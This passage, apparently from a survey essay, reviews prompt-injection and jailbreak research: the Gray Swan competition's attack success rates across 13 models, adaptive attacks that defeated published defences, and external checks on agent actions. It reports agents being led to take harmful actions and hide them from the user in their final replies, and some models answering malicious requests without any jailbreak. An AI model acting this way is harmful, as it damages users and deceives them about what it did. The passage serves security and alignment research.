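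One large set of results on prompt injection comes from a competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran for the security company Gray Swan. UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took part in the work, so it was not independent of the developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from revealing that action. Programs checked most of the actions, and a language model judged most of the replies.

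Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5 per cent chance each time would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. At 8.5 per cent, about 11 attempts would give the same chance. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate during the competition.

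The participants had some advantages over real attackers. They saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they could inject text only once per conversation, so the results do not cover attackers who adapt over several turns.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported success rates near 100 per cent across models and scenarios in an earlier competition. The two competitions used different scenarios and measures, so the fall to single figures is not evidence of progress. The later success rate was the number of successes divided by all attempts, including every failed draft.

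### Old lessons, new people

The cycle of confident defence and quick defeat recurred. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that most defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections are no longer tested against strong adaptive attacks. Their designers tend to test them on fixed sets of prompts that worked on earlier models. The paper describes this as worse than the state of adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. The comparison is harsh but reasonable, since a researcher in 2015 would at least have computed new adversarial examples for the network being defended.

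Some of the failures resemble earlier ones. Circuit Breakers, a defence that acts on a model's internal activity, is meant to interrupt harmful replies. Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler defeated both released versions every time after making three changes to an attack that the defence's designers had already used. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts this result and calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for a credible safety claim. It takes the method from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), which broke thirteen image defences.

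Schwinn and colleagues expected fewer such re-evaluations for language models because the attacks take so much time and computing power, but within a year researchers had again defeated many published defences. The techniques for checking a result transferred to language models less well than the principle of checking it. Certificates such as those from randomised smoothing are hard to extend to models of this size, and researchers have not agreed on a budget against which to plot an attacker's success.

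Some of the researchers were also the same. Zico Kolter, who had helped develop randomised smoothing, is a senior author of the Gray Swan paper, and Ivan Evtimov, who had put stickers on stop signs, is a co-author. Stephan Günnemann, who had attacked graph networks, co-wrote the call for simpler objectives. People who remembered the earlier failures were now a small part of a much larger field.

Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do, changed how researchers look for attacks. People could hardly match gradient-based methods at finding attacks on image models, but human ingenuity is useful for text attacks, and competitions pay the public for it. Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes for its competition, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the developer Reflection,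 the competition took place repeatedly through August 2026. Each round uses new scenarios and models, which keeps the competition from becoming another fixed collection of old prompts but makes the rounds hard to compare.

Alignment researchers also studied these inputs, but to find out whether training had given a model the behaviour its developer intended. An attack can show that the training failed to do so, even if no criminal would use that attack. Alignment researchers contributed methods such as training a model to reason about its rules before it answers. Their involvement also made results harder to interpret, because a harmful reply may mean either that an attack overcame the model's training or that the training never covered the request. UK AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

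The programmer Simon Willison likened prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but a language model receives both as one stream of text, a problem that the security writer Bruce Schneier has also described. This suggests that training the model to ignore bad instructions will never be fully reliable, and that ordinary software should limit what the model can do. In his 2025 keynote, Biggio similarly said that securing a model in isolation is difficult, and called for more research on whole systems.

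*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examines defences of this type, which check an agent's actions from outside the model. It contrasts them with defences inside the model, for which attack success rose from near zero in the original reports to over 90 per cent under adaptive attack. Against the one external defence it tested, ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6 per cent. These results are preliminary, come from three runs and have not been peer-reviewed. The adaptive attack may also have been weak, since it did worse than the ordinary one. External limits also require someone to specify in advance which actions are dangerous. A rule that lets an assistant mark emails as read would not have protected the user who missed the deadline.
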